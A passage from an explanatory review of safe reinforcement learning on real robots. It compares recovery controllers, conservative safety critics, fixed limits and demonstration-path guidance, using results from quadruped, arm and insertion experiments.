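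For the 12.7 kg four-legged robot, the warning states were a body height below 20 cm or above 30 cm, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, and too much sideways or rolling speed. The method is meant to return control to the learner only when an approximate model predicts that the learner's next few actions will keep the robot out of these states. Without this lookahead, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The training data contain the action the learner proposed, with a penalty of 1 if the recovery controller overruled it, so the learner gradually stops triggering interventions.

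The simulated results for a "catwalk" gait, with the feet close together, show how the settings affect learning. Recovery RL, an earlier method, hands control to a recovery policy when a learned critic predicts danger.

| Version | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Lookahead of 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Lookahead of 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
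| 0.16 seconds, strictest warning set | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead cut falls by more than half and reduced reward only slightly. Widening the set of warning states reduced reward much more, because the recovery policy was in control so often that the learner got little practice.

On the real robot, Yang and colleagues ran three tasks:

- It learned to walk with less energy in 45 minutes, without a fall. The new gait used 34% less energy than the standard trot.
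- It learned the catwalk in 29 minutes, also without a fall.
- It practised balancing on two legs for 28 minutes and fell fewer than five times.

These times add up to 102 minutes, although the abstract gives 115. If falls happen at a constant rate, 74 minutes without one is compatible with an average of one fall every 25 minutes, by the same rule that gave 3/n for episodes. The result is still impressive for 2022, because the competing methods without a recovery controller could not collect the data for one update without falling.

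Several choices made the tasks easier. The learner set only the timing of the steps and, in the catwalk, the position of the feet, while a conventional controller computed the motor torques. The balancing policy was pretrained in simulation. The robot's computer was too slow for the lookahead, so the recovery controller kept control for one second each time it took over. The hardware experiments therefore did not test the predictive handover.

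The share of steps under the recovery controller shows how well the learned policy could keep the robot safe without help. In the energy task, this share fell from 20% to almost zero. In the balancing task, it was still 67.5% at the end, so the robot's safety depended mostly on the recovery controller.

Yang and colleagues saw the recovery controller fail occasionally, either because it was imperfect or because the warning came too late. A recovery controller also protects only against the kind of failure used to define the warning states. If those states are defined by the body's tilt and height, for example, a robot can overload its joints without triggering the controller.

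SOOPER, the 2026 method tested on a race car, applies the same idea to a limit on cost. It uses learned models of the robot to determine when to hand over control, whereas Yang and colleagues used textbook equations for a walking body.

### When a learned critic decides

An engineer who cannot write down the warning states can train a critic to recognise them. Recovery RL's critic was trained in simulation on a policy designed to reach failures, and it was far too cautious on the real robot. During the first update of the catwalk task, the recovery controller ran for 75.6% of the steps with the critic, compared with 6.8% with hand-written warning states, and the robot did not fall in either case. In the simulated catwalk, the critic restricted the learner heavily but still allowed the most falls in the table, so it intervened often but missed some of the states that needed it.

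*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a critic designed to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. The critic predicts the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure, and its training pushes these predictions upwards for actions the data do not cover. The robot samples actions from its policy until one has a predicted probability below a threshold.

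The paper bounds the probability of failure at every update during training. Roughly, this probability is at most the threshold, plus an allowance for limited data and another for the change in the policy, minus the critic's average overestimate. If the critic overestimates by enough, the probability stays below the threshold.

The method's safety depends mostly on that condition. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the critic predicts a 4% risk for a hard push-off whose true risk is 15%. The robot will perform it, however accurate the critic is on average elsewhere. Drawing actions until one passes also favours those whose risk the critic has underestimated, as happens with cost critics. The method requires no equations for the robot, but its critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them, and these must come from the robot or from a sufficiently accurate simulator.

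### Fences and a demonstrated path

The simplest check is a set of fixed limits, such as ENPIRE's limits on the arm's positions and motions. Xiao and colleagues build these limits with human feedback before training and then lock them, so the coding agents can change the learning algorithm but not the limits. This is a sensible precaution when agents constantly revise the program that controls the robot.

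To set a fixed limit on where an arm can move, the engineer only needs to know a region that is large enough for the task and contains nothing the arm must not hit. The learner can explore freely within that region, but the limit doesn't prevent harm there. The arm can still bend a pin against the board or hit a hand that reaches in. It can also overshoot the boundary if the limit stops it only once it crosses. At half a metre per second, the arm travels 2.5 cm in the 50 milliseconds that a slow control loop might take to react.

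ENPIRE reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as pushing a block into place and cutting a zip tie, after the hours of robot time already described for pins and blocks. Each rollout allowed eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99% overall, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how many contacts went wrong.

AutoSERL, the system that learns from a single demonstration, replaces the fence with a path that keeps a safe distance from obstacles. At every step, it compares the gripper's position with a section of this path that moves forward in time. If the gripper has strayed more than 2 cm, the system steers it only towards a point further along the path, so that the arm never repeats what it has already done. If the arm makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps near the object, the system treats it as stuck, returns it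 to a safe point and replays the demonstration.

This guidance severely restricts exploration, but it made learning much faster. SERL, the same kind of learner without the guidance, trained for as long as AutoSERL and started with 20 demonstrations instead of one. In tests that AutoSERL passed 50 times out of 50, SERL inserted a USB connector 20 times, never inserted a power plug, and succeeded at most 6 times in each of the three hanging tasks. Where reward is rare, most of the motions that the guidance rules out would have taught the learner nothing.

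Liu, Yu and colleagues permanently switch off the guidance once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, at least when the starting position is fixed. The policy can then find faster movements than the demonstrated one, but it continues training without protection after only one such episode. Even with the guidance on, the path is safe only if the scene hasn't changed since the demonstration. The rule doesn't detect a mug left on the path, and a gripper within 2 cm of the path can still press too hard.

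### Has the hard part moved to engineering?

To a large extent, these methods make learning safe by having someone solve the safety problem first. The air-hockey arm needed its 21 limits and a second robot to return the puck. Yang and colleagues adjusted their warning states by running a random policy on the real robot, and counted falls only during the learning that followed. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues call it an open problem to write limits that a robot with weak motors can always obey. If an engineer gets such a limit wrong, the check fails when the robot needs it.

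Even so, the safety engineering is usually easier than the task. Keeping the mallet off the table requires the designer to know where the table is, while scoring requires the robot to know how the puck drifts. On the real table, the puck drifted more on one side because the air flow was uneven. The planner did not adapt to this and scored 30% of the time, while the learner adapted using its own shots.

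A fixed check also removes the need for separate evidence that each of the trotting robot's 50 policies is safe. A single claim about the check covers them all, and an engineer can test that claim on a bench before learning begins. But a mistake in the check, such as a wrong mass, affects all 50 policies.

On the trotting robot, a barrier filter can keep the joint angles within their limits and cap the motor torque, and a recovery controller can prevent most falls. The limit of 25 overloaded steps still needs a cost critic or a learned model, with a margin for its errors, because it depends on contact forces, for which an engineer rarely has a good formula.
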